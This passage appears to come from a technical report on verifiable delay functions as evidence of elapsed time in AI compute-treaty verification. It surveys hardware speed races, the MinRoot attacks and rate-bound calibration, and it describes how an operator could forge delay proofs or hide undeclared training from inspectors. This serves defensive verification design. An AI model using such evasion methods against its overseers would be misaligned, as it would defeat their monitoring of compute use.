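Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of the squarings. The powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 exponents, so only the exponent's remainder after division by 60 matters. For *T* = 1000, the exponent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. From 2² onward, powers of two modulo 60 cycle through 4, 8, 16 and 32, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 16. The answer is 2¹⁶ mod 77 = 9, which takes four squarings instead of a thousand.

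With a real modulus, the same trick finishes a thirty-year chain in a fraction of a second. The result is identical to an honest one, so no check can distinguish them. Someone who knows the factors can also prove false results. If the prime is 7, for example, they can find the proof 34 for the false result *y* = 5 in the five-step chain, because 34⁷ × 2⁴ = 5 mod 77.

The verifier therefore has to know who chose *N*. If an American agency generated it, China has no reason to believe an American company that reports a thirty-day delay. The two states could generate *N* together in a ceremony that reveals the factors to neither of them. They could also pick a random number so large that nobody could factor it, but Boneh and colleagues consider this second option impractical because squaring numbers of that size leaves too much room for parallel work.

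Wesolowski's proof also works in a class group, a different structure in which elements can be multiplied and squared. A single public prime defines the group. The trapdoor would be the number of elements in the group, but even the person who picked the prime doesn't know how to calculate it. Chia's *Proof of Time (VDFs)* describes a cryptocurrency that uses class groups for this reason and derives a new 1,024-bit prime from every challenge. Chia notes that class-group software is less tested than software for ordinary moduli, and that its optimisations are less well known. Some primes produce weak groups, so neither side should be free to choose the prime.

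### Proving a record's age without a witness

An operator can use a record's hash as the input to a VDF. Nobody could have started the calculation before the record existed, so a valid result after *T* steps proves that the record is at least *T*/*R* seconds old. The operator doesn't have to send the hash to anyone until the audit.

The proof becomes less useful as the audit gets later. Suppose the operator in the treaty dispute starts a chain from the hash of its final weights ten days before the agreement takes effect. Inspectors arrive sixty days after it takes effect, when the chain has run for seventy days. To show that the weights existed before the agreement took effect, the chain must prove that they are more than sixty days old, so the speed ratio must be below 70/60, or about 1.17. If the inspectors arrive a year after the agreement takes effect, the ratio must be below 375/365,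 or about 1.03. A witness's receipt from the day the run ended would still be accurate to the minute at either audit.

Landerreche and colleagues analyse this simple scheme and a stronger version. In the simple scheme, a forger whose machine is *α* times as fast as the honest one can make any record appear up to *α* times as old as it is. The forger can also take over an honest chain that has run for a hundred days and extend it at the faster machine's speed.

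The stronger version links many delays in a chain of blocks. Each block contains a record, the hash of the previous block, the result of a delay, and that delay's start and end times. The prover signs the input to each delay. A verifier checks each delay against its stated duration, so surplus steps in one block can't make up for missing steps in another. Changing an old date alters the input to the next delay, so a forger has to compute that delay again.

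A forger who wants to add *τ* days to a record's age therefore has to start from scratch. In *e* days of real time, the fast machine must do the steps that an honest machine would do in *e* + *τ* days:

αe ≥ e + τ, so e ≥ τ/(α − 1)

With a machine twice as fast, adding ten days takes ten days. With one only 10% faster, it takes a hundred.

A forged age also can't exceed *α* times the time since the forger got control of the signing key. If a thief stole the key ten days ago and has a machine twice as fast, a verifier can still trust any age above twenty days. This limit protects an honest archive if its key is later stolen. It helps less in the treaty dispute, because the operator has held its own key from the beginning and may have been dishonest all along.

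One machine can date many records this way because a block can hold the root of a Merkle tree. Wesolowski's VDF works well here because the prover can stop squaring at any point without fixing *T* in advance. But the machine must run continuously, and the chain shows only the latest date each record could have been created, so an operator can make a record look newer by starting the chain late.

### Delays between weight snapshots

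A comment on the online post *what would a compute monitoring plan look like* suggests using VDFs to limit how quickly anyone can train a model. The operator would hash the weights at each snapshot and prove that a minimum time had passed before the next one. It would also supply a zk-SNARK, a short proof that a calculation was correct which doesn't reveal the data, to show that a stated number of training operations leads from one snapshot to the next. The comment gives only an outline, but the scheme could work as follows:

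1. The operator hashes the first snapshot and uses the hash as the input to a delay of *T* steps.
2. When the delay ends, the operator puts its result in a record with the hash of the second snapshot.
3. The hash of this record becomes the input to the next delay.
4. A zk-SNARK for each pair of snapshots shows that at most *X* operations separate them.

Suppose *X* is 10^22 FLOP and each delay takes at least a day. A declared run of 10^24 FLOP then needs a hundred intervals and at least a hundred days. The cluster of 10,000 H100s could do the computation for each interval in about 42 minutes.

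As described, however, the delays wouldn't slow the training, because the weights don't depend on their results. The operator could train at full speed, save all hundred snapshots within three days, and then run the hundred delays on them with the finished model already in use. To prevent this, the rules could require the operator to derive the order of the training data for each stretch from the result of the preceding delay. The next stretch of training couldn't begin until the delay was over, and the zk-SNARK would have to show that the operator had used the right order.

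Even this wouldn't keep the 10,000 AI chips idle, because the delay runs on a single fast processor. In the rest of each day, the chips could perform about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP on an undeclared model, more than three times the treaty's total allowance for further training. The snapshots, delays and proofs of the declared run would look the same. The operator could also use the undeclared model to write training data for the declared one, and a proof that the arithmetic was correct wouldn't show where the data came from.

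The scheme therefore limits only how soon the operator can present a certified model. This has some value if the law forbids selling uncertified models, because the operator could get a certificate for a secretly trained model only by repeating its training at the permitted pace. The scheme doesn't stop the operator from using the secret model internally. Detecting that would require an account of everything the chips did, such as the compute receipts described earlier. The zk-SNARKs are a further obstacle, because generating one with known methods takes far more computing than the calculation it covers.

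### Precomputation and fresh challenges

Starting a delay computation early does not matter when the aim is to prove a record's age, but it defeats a computation meant to cover a particular period. Suppose an authority orders a thirty-day pause and asks the operator for a thirty-day delay computation that starts from the hash of a signed declaration. The operator could have written the declaration and run the computation months earlier, then kept the result. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova point out that a result prepared in advance is identical to one calculated on the day, so it does not show when the work began.

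Their protocol from September 2026, Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations, combines the delay with a beacon and witnesses:

1. A beacon publishes a session number, an unpredictable value *r* and the time *t*₀.
2. The prover hashes *r* together with the session number, the hash of its message, the number of steps *T* and a description of the VDF parameters. The hash becomes the VDF's input.
3. The prover runs the VDF and sends the message, result and proof to the witnesses.
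4. Each witness records the hash of this response and the time *t*₁ in a public log.
5. The verifier checks the records, recalculates the input, verifies the proof and compares *t*₁ − *t*₀ with a limit fixed in advance.

The input depends on the message and *T* as well as *r*, so the prover can't reuse the result for another message or delay. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova distinguish four claims that such a response might support, each with its own requirements.

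| Claim | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| The result is correct | A valid VDF proof |
| Somebody did *T* sequential steps after a certain event | A VDF without shortcuts, and an input that nobody could know before the event |
| Somebody responded within a certain time | The above, with an unpredictable challenge and reliable records of its release and of the response |
| A particular party responded | A signature key, credential or registration that identifies the party |

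A signature would still show only who submitted the response. The prover might have rented a faster machine in another country, so the protocol gives no information about the prover's own chips.

For the training pause, the claim about sequential steps is enough. If the delay includes a value released on the first day, a valid result means that at least *T*/*R* seconds have passed since then. *Verifiable Delay Tokens for Privacy-Preserving Time Enforcement* (Bakshi, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, applies the same idea to websites that want visitors to wait before trying again. The website issues a challenge and later accepts the finished delay without keeping a record of the visitor or relying on a synchronised clock. Fairness between different devices and guarantees of absolute time are outside the draft's scope. A website can do without them because a rough delay is enough to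 discourage abuse, but a treaty that sets a thirty-day pause needs both.

### What an early answer reveals

The protocol's main proposition concerns responses that arrive too soon. Suppose that nobody knew *r* before *t*₀, the beacon and witness records are honest, the hash function is sound, and no adversary can exceed the rate bound *R* or find a shortcut through the VDF. If the verifier accepts a response with

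t₁ − t₀ < T/R

then, except with negligible probability, no adversary within the rate bound could have produced it after the release of *r*. To allow for clock errors and network delays, the verifier adds a margin *ε* to the left side.

For example, if *R* is one million steps per second and *T* is 3.6 billion steps, the delay should take at least an hour. If a valid response reaches the witnesses after fifty minutes and the margin is ten seconds, at least one assumption is false. Somebody may have a machine faster than the rate bound, know the trapdoor or have found a better algorithm. The beacon may have leaked *r*, or a clock may be wrong. The response doesn't show which of these happened or who was responsible.

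An early response can refute a rate bound, but one that arrives on time can't confirm it, because the owner of a faster machine can wait before sending it. Two states could offer a prize for early responses, which might prompt companies with fast hardware to reveal it, but a state that planned to exploit a secret machine would not enter.

A VDF adds evidence about elapsed time only when the verifier lacks a trustworthy record of the start or end. If the verifier trusts both the beacon and the witnesses, their records already give the elapsed time, and the protocol mainly tests hardware speed.

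Yesmukhanov and Tlessova also timed an existing VDF program on an Apple M4 computer, using Wesolowski's proof with 512-bit parameters. They ran ten trials at each of six delays, four of which appear here.

| Steps | Time to evaluate | Time to verify | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 9,976 |
| 3,981 | 41.6 ms | 12.2 ms | 95,743 |
| 158,489 | 1.14 s | 11.8 ms | 138,988 |
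| 1,000,000 | 7.02 s | 11.7 ms | 142,413 |

At 100 steps, verification takes as long as evaluation. At a million steps, it is 600 times as fast, and it would still take only milliseconds for a thirty-day delay, which is about 370 billion steps at the measured rate of about 142,000 steps per second. Rates are lower for short delays because of fixed overhead. The benchmark covers only the VDF, without a live beacon or witnesses, and tests one program on one computer. The measured rate would be unsafe as a rate bound because an adversary may have specialised hardware. At that rate, the M4 would take seven hours instead of one to compute the example's delay of 3.6 billion steps.

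### Factoring, quantum computers and hash functions

Even a correct rate bound is useless if somebody finds a shortcut. For delays modulo *N*, the obvious shortcut is to factor *N*. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number (a product of two secret primes, published to test factoring methods), so a safe *N* has to be considerably longer than 829 bits.

An AI company under investigation may own enough computing power to factor a short modulus and then forge any delay that depends on it. A longer modulus prevents this but makes each squaring slower. Old proofs are also at risk, because someone who factors *N* in 2035 could immediately produce a chain that seems to have run since 2026. A verifier would then need separate evidence, such as a witness's receipt, that the proof existed before anyone could have known the factors.

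It is less clear whether a fast method exists that doesn't involve factoring. Boneh and colleagues cite a proof by Rotem and Segev that speeding up repeated squaring is equivalent to factoring for algorithms that use only basic arithmetic modulo *N*. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that exploit how the numbers are written. Some other VDF designs avoid secret factors by working modulo a known prime, but Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) found ways to shorten the delay in three of them, including MinRoot.

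A large enough quantum computer would break repeated squaring. Shor's algorithm can calculate the number of elements in both a class group and a group based on *N*, so switching between them doesn't help. A state that built such a machine in secret could forge delays undetected.

Hash chains have no such trapdoor, so a VDF built only from a hash function would be attractive. *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model* (Guan, Riazanov and Yuan, 2025) proves that such a VDF is impossible in the standard theoretical model of hashing. The model replaces the hash function with a completely random function that all parties can use only by submitting inputs and receiving outputs.

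Their attack is easiest to follow when every input has exactly one acceptable result. Suppose the verifier makes at most *t* queries to the random function, far fewer than the honest prover's *T*. In each round, the attacker invents a function that agrees with every real output it has learned so far and runs Eval on it. The attacker then queries the real function, in parallel, on all the inputs used in that run. If the run gave a wrong result, these queries must reveal at least one new output that the verifier uses to check the right result. Otherwise, a function combining the real and invented outputs would make the verifier accept both results. The verifier uses at most *t* outputs, so at most *t* rounds can give a wrong result, and the majority result after 2*t* + 1 rounds is right. Guan and colleagues extend the attack to VDFs for which a second acceptable result may exist but is infeasible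 to find.

The model counts only queries to the hash function, not other computing, so the attack doesn't give anyone a faster machine. It shows that a VDF needs something more than a hash function used as a black box. VDFs can still be built on the assumption that repeated squaring is slow, or from hash chains with a zk-SNARK or similar proof, because such proofs work with the internal steps of the hash function. *Impossibility of VDFs in the ROM* (Abusalah, Azari and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to VDFs whose setup makes secret random choices.

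The result depends on uniqueness, which dating a record doesn't require. Guan and colleagues note that proofs of sequential work, which drop the uniqueness requirement, exist in the same model. In these schemes, the prover adds links between distant steps of a hash chain, so that skipping many steps leaves many inconsistencies for a few random checks to find. *On the Compressed-Oracle Technique, and Post-Quantum Security of Proofs of Sequential Work* (Chung, Fehr and colleagues, 2021) extended the security analysis to attackers with quantum computers. This makes proofs of sequential work a safer basis than repeated squaring for an age proof that has to last for decades, though they depend just as much on the rate bound.

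## How much faster one machine can be than another

Most of the public evidence for choosing a rate bound comes from races to finish long chains of squarings. The longest race began in April 1999 at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science.

### The LCS35 puzzle

The laboratory marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule, which it would open once somebody solved a time-lock puzzle that Rivest designed to take another 35 years. The puzzle, called LCS35, requires 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number, according to the trading firm Jane Street. Rivest calculated that total from a speed of 3,000 squarings per second in 1999. He assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that.

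Two solvers finished the LCS35 puzzle in 2019, fifteen years early. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, got the answer on 15 April after 3 years and 3 months of computing, according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). A group called Cryptophage got it on 10 May after two months. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Fabrot used an Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary desktop processor, with a free arithmetic library called GMP. Cryptophage used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, and a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University.

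Åberg (2019), in *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* on GMP's mailing list, quotes Fabrot's figure of about 22 minutes per billion squarings on the desktop processor, or 1,320 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) each. An earlier message from Åberg (2019) in the thread quotes 70 nanoseconds per squaring for Cryptophage's FPGA, which makes it about 19 times as fast. At that speed the whole puzzle takes 65 days, which fits the reported two months.

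Rivest's growth rates imply about 65,000 squarings per second by 2019. Fabrot's processor was 12 times as fast as that, and the FPGA was 220 times as fast. The forecast put clock speeds at about 10 GHz by 2012, which was too high, since Fabrot's processor ran at about 4 GHz. The forecast of squarings per second was still too low because it assumed too many clock cycles per squaring. According to Fabrot (2019), in the same thread, the original estimate was 3,300 squarings per second at 500 MHz, or about 150,000 cycles per squaring. Fabrot's run used about 5,150.

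### Progress, software and type of chip

Squaring on ordinary computers became about 230 times as fast over twenty years, according to Granlund (2019), a GMP maintainer who compared a recent AMD processor with a Pentium 3 from 1999. Higher clock speed accounts for a factor of about 5, and multiplying 64-bit numbers directly instead of 32-bit ones accounts for another factor of 3 or 4. Granlund attributes the rest, a factor of 12 to 15, to better algorithms and programming in GMP. Fabrot adds that some processor instructions now take fewer cycles. A forecast of a machine's speed can therefore be badly wrong even if it predicts the hardware correctly.

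The two solvers finished within a month of each other, so the nineteenfold gap between them has other causes. Fabrot acknowledged that he had not used GMP's most efficient functions or the fastest processor, and estimated that a better run would take about two years. That is about 790 nanoseconds per squaring, so software and choice of processor account for a factor of about 1.7. The FPGA would still be 11 times as fast as that better run. This remaining gap is due to both the chip and Öztürk's algorithm, and their effects are hard to separate because the algorithm relies on circuits that a desktop processor lacks.

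Rivest set a successor puzzle in 2019 that requires 2⁵⁶ squarings modulo a 3,072-bit number, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). It should last at least 15 years according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, while Rivest spoke of a target of 50. Solving it in 15 years would take an average of 150 million squarings per second, and solving it in 50 would take 46 million. At Cryptophage's speed the puzzle would take about 160 years, so both timescales depend on much faster hardware. The puzzle also has shorter "milestone" versions, the easiest with 2²⁸ squarings, whose solutions could show outsiders roughly how fast the leading machines are.

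### Contests and custom chips

The VDF Alliance, a partnership that included the Ethereum Foundation and the hardware company Supranational, wanted fast designs to be public so that honest users could have them too. According to Supranational's *About VDFs*, an attacker should be no more than about ten times as fast as the general public. The gap between the two LCS35 solvers was twice that limit.

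In 2019 the alliance started a contest for the fastest squaring modulo a 1,024-bit number. All the first-round entries started from Öztürk's design and targeted the same FPGA, so differences in speed came only from changes to the design. Anyone could rent the FPGA from Amazon's cloud for less than $3 an hour. Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019) records that the best entry, by Eric Pearson, cut the time per squaring from 50 to 28.6 nanoseconds. Pearson moved the lookup tables into memory spread across the chip and rebuilt the adders around the chip's built-in carry circuits. In the second round Pearson reached 25.2 nanoseconds, about twice as fast as the starting design.

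The final round encouraged other algorithms. A Jane Street engineer won it with a design that took 46 nanoseconds but used only a third of the FPGA. According to Jane Street, a version scaled up to the whole chip would have solved LCS35 in a little over two months, about the same time as Cryptophage, which ran a quite different algorithm on the same kind of FPGA.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) can be faster still, because it is built for one task. Supranational made one for MinRoot, a delay function that the Ethereum Foundation designed for its blockchain. Each round of MinRoot takes a fifth root modulo a known prime of about 256 bits, which requires about 254 squarings. *Analysis of MinRoot* (Leurent, Mennink and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chip does one squaring per clock cycle of 0.9 nanoseconds and a whole round in about 230 nanoseconds.

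Class groups are the alternative that avoids secret factors. In *Low-latency Hardware Architecture for VDF Evaluation in Class Groups*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues describe a class-group accelerator that takes 7.1 microseconds per step, which is 3.6 times as fast as good software on an Intel Core i9-9900X. The accelerator's squaring circuit is about twice as fast as earlier hardware. These figures come from simulating the circuit, not from a finished chip.

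| Machine | Calculation | Number size (bits) | Time per step | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical computer, 1999 (estimate) | Squaring modulo *N* | 2,048 | 333 μs | 3,000 |
| Intel Core i7-6700 (Fabrot) | Squaring modulo *N* | 2,048 | 1.32 μs | 760,000 |
| FPGA (Cryptophage) | Squaring modulo *N* | 2,048 | 70 ns | 14 million |
| FPGA, contest starting design | Squaring modulo *N* | 1,024 | 50 ns | 20 million |
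| FPGA, Pearson's second-round design | Squaring modulo *N* | 1,024 | 25.2 ns | 40 million |
| 12 nm ASIC for MinRoot | Squaring modulo a known prime | 256 | 0.9 ns | 1.1 billion |
| Intel Core i9-9900X | Class-group step | 2,048 | 26 μs | 39,000 |
| 28 nm class-group design | Class-group step | 2,048 | 7.1 μs | 141,000 |

Only rows with the same calculation and number size give a true speed ratio. The MinRoot chip takes 1/28 as long per squaring as Pearson's FPGA, but its numbers are a quarter as long and its modulus is a fixed prime. The Apple M4 in Yesmukhanov and Tlessova's benchmark took about 7 microseconds per step, almost the same as the class-group accelerator, but with 512-bit parameters instead of 2,048-bit ones. The accelerator's results don't apply directly to the cryptocurrency Chia because Chia uses 1,024-bit primes.

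A longer modulus tends to widen the lead of special hardware over a desktop computer. FPGAs running Öztürk's design took 50 nanoseconds at 1,024 bits and 70 at 2,048, an increase of 40%, although these figures come from different builds. On an ordinary processor, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of small multiplications in the simplest method, and the processor can do only a few of them at a time.

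### Why extra processors don't help but better circuits do

Parts of a single squaring can run in parallel. The contest designs split a 1,024-bit number into about 64 words of 16 or 17 bits and multiply all the pairs of words at once. Squaring uses the product of each pair of different words twice, so the circuit can calculate it once and double it. It therefore needs only about 2,100 small multipliers, and any more would sit idle. A tree of adders then combines the products.

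After that, the speed depends on the circuit's depth (the number of logic gates a signal must pass through one after another) and on the time each gate and wire takes. Carrying is a major source of delay. When 1 is added to 999,999, the carry has to travel through every digit, and the same happens with long binary numbers. Öztürk's design gives each word a spare bit to hold its carry, so the carry travels only to the neighbouring word. It also replaces the division by *N* with lookup tables that hold the remainders of large powers of two.

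A higher clock speed helps only if the number of cycles per squaring stays the same. The Jane Street design ran at 65 MHz, about a sixtieth of the speed of Fabrot's processor, but needed only three cycles per squaring. Chip designers often divide a circuit into more stages, which raises the clock speed and lets several calculations pass through at once. That increases total output, but each result takes longer because the signal has to stop at every stage. The Jane Street engineer therefore used as few stages as possible.

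AI chips are built for total output. *Hardware Accelerated RSA*, a talk transcript, gives the example of an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics processor, which has about 4,600 cores but takes longer on each operation.

The operator in the treaty dispute could not speed up a delay computation with its 10,000 H100s, but a rival could finish it sooner with one well-designed squaring chip.

*Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring* (Wesolowski and Williams, 2020) proves a minimum depth for any circuit, however wide, that squares 2,048-bit numbers. This depth is measured in gates, so a verifier who wants a limit in seconds still has to estimate how fast the best factory's gates are.

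### Factories and countries

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or process node, after a length in nanometres, and smaller nodes usually have faster transistors. Leurent and colleagues give rough prices from a discussion with Supranational. A production run costs about €75 million at 5 nm and €2 million at 12 nm, so a designer would pay 37 times as much to halve the time it takes to look up a value in a large memory table. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) reports that Supranational also thought the MinRoot chip could become up to three times as fast with a better layout, a smaller node and larger lookup tables.

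Countries differ in their access to the newest chip factories, and US export controls restrict China's. These figures suggest that using older factories slows a machine by a factor of two or three, which is less than the elevenfold gap between a good desktop processor and an FPGA. The accelerator that Zhu and colleagues at Nanjing University based on a 28 nm process would still beat the Intel processor, which uses a newer 14 nm process. A state with only older factories could therefore outrun an honest company that runs software on the latest desktop computer.

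Skill may be scarcer than equipment. Of the 18 teams that signed up for the first round of the FPGA contest, five submitted designs, and only two of the designs fully worked. Both came from professionals with hardware experience. A government can hire such people, and it needs only one finished chip to run a chain, so it would leave few of the traces that buying an AI cluster does.

None of the measurements above compares an ASIC with an FPGA on 2,048-bit squaring, but a crude estimate is possible. In the model that Biryukov and colleagues use, a multiplier's delay grows with the logarithm of the number's length, so going from 256 to 2,048 bits would raise the MinRoot chip's time from 0.9 nanoseconds to only about 1.2. But the larger circuit would have about 64 times the area and wires about eight times as long, and if wire length determined the delay, a squaring would take about 7 nanoseconds.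 On these assumptions, a custom chip would be 10 to 60 times as fast as Cryptophage's FPGA. A verifier who took the nineteenfold gap of 2019 as the largest possible speed ratio could therefore greatly underestimate how much faster another machine can be.

### Faster algorithms

A new algorithm can break a rate bound that held for every existing program. The best-documented case is MinRoot, which Ethereum planned to use to stop participants from steering the random values that decide who adds the next blocks. Its designers claimed that even 2¹²⁸ processors could not make the calculation more than twice as fast. In April 2023 the Ethereum Foundation invited a group of cryptographers to test this claim, and within three days they had found ways to break it in theory.

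The attack works because the root of a product is the product of the roots. In a small example modulo the prime 103, the attacker has stored the fifth roots of 2 and 3, which are 17 and 24, and now needs the fifth root of 59. The stored roots don't help directly because 59 is prime. But adding 103 gives 162, which equals 59 modulo 103 and so has the same root. Since 162 = 2 × 3⁴, the root is 17 × 24⁴, or 15 modulo 103. This takes a few multiplications, some of which a tree of multipliers can do in parallel.

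With MinRoot's 256-bit prime *p*, the attacker checks about 67 million candidates: *x*, *x* + *p*, *x* + 2*p* and so on. At least one of them is likely to be a product of small primes and at most one medium-sized prime. Each processor tests a different small prime and needs only one division to find which candidates are multiples of that prime. Leurent and colleagues estimate that the attack takes as long as 13 squarings, which makes it about 20 times as fast as the usual method, which takes about 256. The attack needs 2²⁹ (about 540 million) processors and a table with about a trillion entries.

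This estimate ignores communication time, although the processors must exchange results in every round. A twentyfold speed-up leaves about 11.5 nanoseconds per round, in which light travels about 3.5 metres, so all 540 million processors would have to fit into a space no wider than that. At one watt each, the figure Leurent and colleagues use for their physical limits, they would draw about 540 megawatts, a third of the output of the world's largest nuclear reactor. Nobody is likely to build this machine, but smaller versions of the attack are more plausible. A speed-up of 3.7 needs about 34 million processors, and an attack on Veedo, a similar function with a 128-bit prime, needs about 8,000.

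Biryukov and colleagues published the attacks in 2024 and reported that Ethereum had put its plans for MinRoot on hold, although the chip already existed. The invited group had also proved that MinRoot's rounds must be computed one after another, but the proof treated each root as an indivisible random step, and the attacks succeeded inside that step.

Repeated squaring has the same multiplicative property, so the attack works against it in principle. An attacker could store the results of a long run of squarings for every small prime and then skip the whole run. Rotem and Segev's proof doesn't exclude this kind of shortcut, which is based on how numbers are written. A long modulus protects against the attack. For prime moduli, Biryukov and colleagues estimate that their most economical attack needs 2²³ processors at 256 bits but 2⁸⁵ at 2,048 bits. They estimate that nobody could power and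 cool more than about 2⁴⁰ processors in one machine.

Leurent and colleagues also describe a method that gives a smaller gain without finding products of small primes. With about 2,000 processors and a 256-bit modulus, it does five squarings in the time of four, again assuming communication takes no time. A 25% gain would not have harmed Ethereum, which planned for a much larger margin. It would matter for the age proofs in the treaty dispute, where even an audit after sixty days requires a speed ratio below 1.17.

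Cryptographers still rely on repeated squaring. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025), for example, treats it as a well-established assumption that the squarings must be done one after another, and uses this to show that another problem is hard. But the assumption rests mainly on the fact that experts have not found a shortcut. The designers of MinRoot, Veedo and a third function, Sloth++, had likewise assumed that extra processors could not speed up computing roots, until Biryukov and colleagues showed that in theory they could.

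## Choosing delays and safety margins when hardware speeds differ

A finished chain of *T* steps proves *T*/*R* seconds, so a higher rate bound makes the proof weaker. If the honest machine's step rate is *h*, the speed ratio is α = *R*/*h*, and a chain that ran honestly for *d* days proves only

T/R = d/α

days. A 90-day chain proves 90/α days. Forging a 90-day chain from scratch also takes 90/α days on a machine that works at the rate bound, and the result is identical to an honest one. To prove a period of *D* days, the honest machine has to run for α*D* days.

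| Speed ratio | Time a 90-day chain proves, or time to forge it | Time to make a record look ten days older | Honest computing needed to prove a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 69 days | 33 days | 39 days |
| 10 | 9 days | 27 hours | 300 days |
| 20 | 4.5 days | 13 hours | 600 days |

The last column shows that a high ratio also hurts honest operators. With a ratio of 10, an operator who obeyed a thirty-day pause would have to keep its chain running for another nine months to prove it.

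Estimates of the ratio vary widely. Landerreche and colleagues assume it is at most 2 but say they can't guarantee this for real hardware. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) considers 10 reasonable, based on records of enthusiasts running ordinary processors above their rated speed. Those records don't show how fast purpose-built chips can run, and the ratio between the two LCS35 solvers was already about 19.

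### Time limits that favour fast chips

A proof of minimum time has to allow for the fastest machine an adversary might own, while a deadline has to be long enough for the slowest machine an honest party uses.

Suppose an agreement requires every registered chip to answer an hourly challenge with a calculation meant to fill the hour, so that no time remains for undeclared training. The oldest registered chips must be able to finish within the hour, or their owners will fail the test while obeying the rules. But if the calculation takes the oldest chips the full hour, a chip β times as fast has a fraction 1 − 1/β of the hour left for undeclared training.

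In *PoSME*, Condrey (2026) timed one sequential program on 17 ordinary computing platforms, from an Apple computer to large cloud servers. The slowest took 2.3 times as long per step as the fastest. If AI chips differed by the same factor, the fastest would finish in 26 minutes a task that took the slowest an hour, leaving it 34 minutes free. For the 10,000 H100s in the treaty dispute, that spare time would allow about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of hidden work a day, twice the treaty's total allowance for further training.

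A separate limit for each chip model would reduce the slack. The verifier would then need proof of which model each chip is, because an owner could register fast chips as slow ones. The owner could also pass the challenge to a faster machine elsewhere and keep the whole hour.

### Calibrating the rate bound

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova want anyone who relies on a rate bound to publish how they arrived at it. Extended to a treaty that has to last for years, their procedure would look like this:

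1. Declare the class of machines that the bound covers. The declaration names the exact function, parameters and software, and says which special hardware, parallel processing and algorithmic improvements the class includes.
2. Benchmark the fastest machine in the class. Publish the inputs, the number of trials and a conservative rule for turning the measurements into an upper bound.
3. Multiply the result by a factor for future hardware and for machines that their owners keep secret. This gives *R*.
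4. Choose a time margin *ε* for clock error, network delay and the witnesses' own processing. To prove that at least *Δ* seconds passed, require *T* ≥ *R*(*Δ* + *ε*) steps.
5. Publish *R* and *ε* before the first challenge, in enough detail for others to repeat the measurements.
6. Raise *R* when somebody beats it, and recalculate what the existing proofs are worth.

The time margin is negligible for long delays. Five seconds adds 50% to a ten-second delay but only 0.0002% to a thirty-day one. Random variation between runs is also small, with a standard deviation of 1.7% of the median time in Yesmukhanov and Tlessova's longest benchmark.

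The third step matters far more, as the LCS35 puzzle shows. A custom chip might be up to 60 times as fast as Cryptophage's FPGA, so a cautious verifier would set *R* at about 860 million squarings per second. Then the solution that took Cryptophage two months proves only that at least 26 hours passed. If a custom chip could be only 10 times as fast, the same solution would prove that at least about six and a half days passed.

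The safety factor also has to cover hardware progress up to the audit, because a forger can wait for newer machines before starting the false chain. Squaring on ordinary computers became 230 times faster over twenty years, an average gain of 31% a year. At that pace, a bound meant to last five years needs a further factor of about four.

Each revision of *R* applies to old proofs as well as new ones. If the parties double *R*, a 90-day chain that used to prove that at least nine days had passed now proves only four and a half. Compute records should therefore include the number of steps and the function, so that later verifiers can recalculate the minimum time. The agreement should also specify whether a new bound reopens disputes settled under the old one.

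An adversary may build hardware outside the declared class. A bound that covers only commercial processors is easy to measure but no use against a state with its own chip designers. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova acknowledge that no finite set of measurements rules out every conceivable machine.

### Sharing fast machines

The honest side can lower the speed ratio by using better hardware, which is why Supranational and its partners jointly developed squaring machines. Operators don't each need to own one. *Cryptographic timestamping through Sequential Work* (Landerreche, Schaffner and Stevens, 2018) shows how other parties can borrow proofs from a single sequential chain. Borrowing makes a record look younger by a constant amount, however old it is.

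Two rival states could each run the fastest squaring chip they were willing to disclose and let operators add their hashes to both chains. An operator with only a desktop processor would then have evidence as strong as that of the owner of the fastest disclosed machine. But either state might disclose its second-best chip and keep the best one for forging.

Sharing a chain also removes the main advantage of sequential computation, that the operator needs nobody else until the audit. Whoever runs the shared chain could just as easily sign a timestamp. The chain still adds some protection if that party later becomes dishonest, because fabricating a long history would take time.

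### Anchoring the chain outside

Anchoring the chain externally limits backdating regardless of the speed ratio. The operator runs the chain continuously and sends its latest value to a witness or public log at regular intervals.

Suppose the operator sends the chain's current value to a witness every midnight as an anchor. On 10 April, a forger wants to backdate a false usage log to 10 January. Without anchors, a machine with a speed ratio of 20 could compute the ninety days of false history in four and a half days. The anchors prevent this because the witness already holds the chain's value for every midnight since 10 January, and inserting the log there would change all of those values. The forger can insert it only after the last anchor, at the start of 10 April, so even an infinitely fast machine can't backdate it by more than a day.

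Within that day, a forger with a faster machine can still backdate a log. The forged chain has to contain a full day's steps by the next midnight, and the faster machine can compute them in 24/α hours. The forger can therefore start up to 24(1 − 1/α) hours after the last anchor and place the log at the beginning of the day. That allows about five and a half hours of backdating if the speed ratio α is 1.3, and nearly 22 hours if it is 10. At a ratio that high, the chain adds little to what the anchors already prove.

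A whole day between anchors would be too long in the treaty dispute. With hourly anchors, a false date could be off by at most one hour, which is enough time to do about a seventh of the further training allowed.

The chain is more useful when the anchors stop. During a three-day network failure, it would limit backdating to about 17 hours instead of 72 if the speed ratio were 1.3. With a ratio of 10, the limit would be 65 hours.

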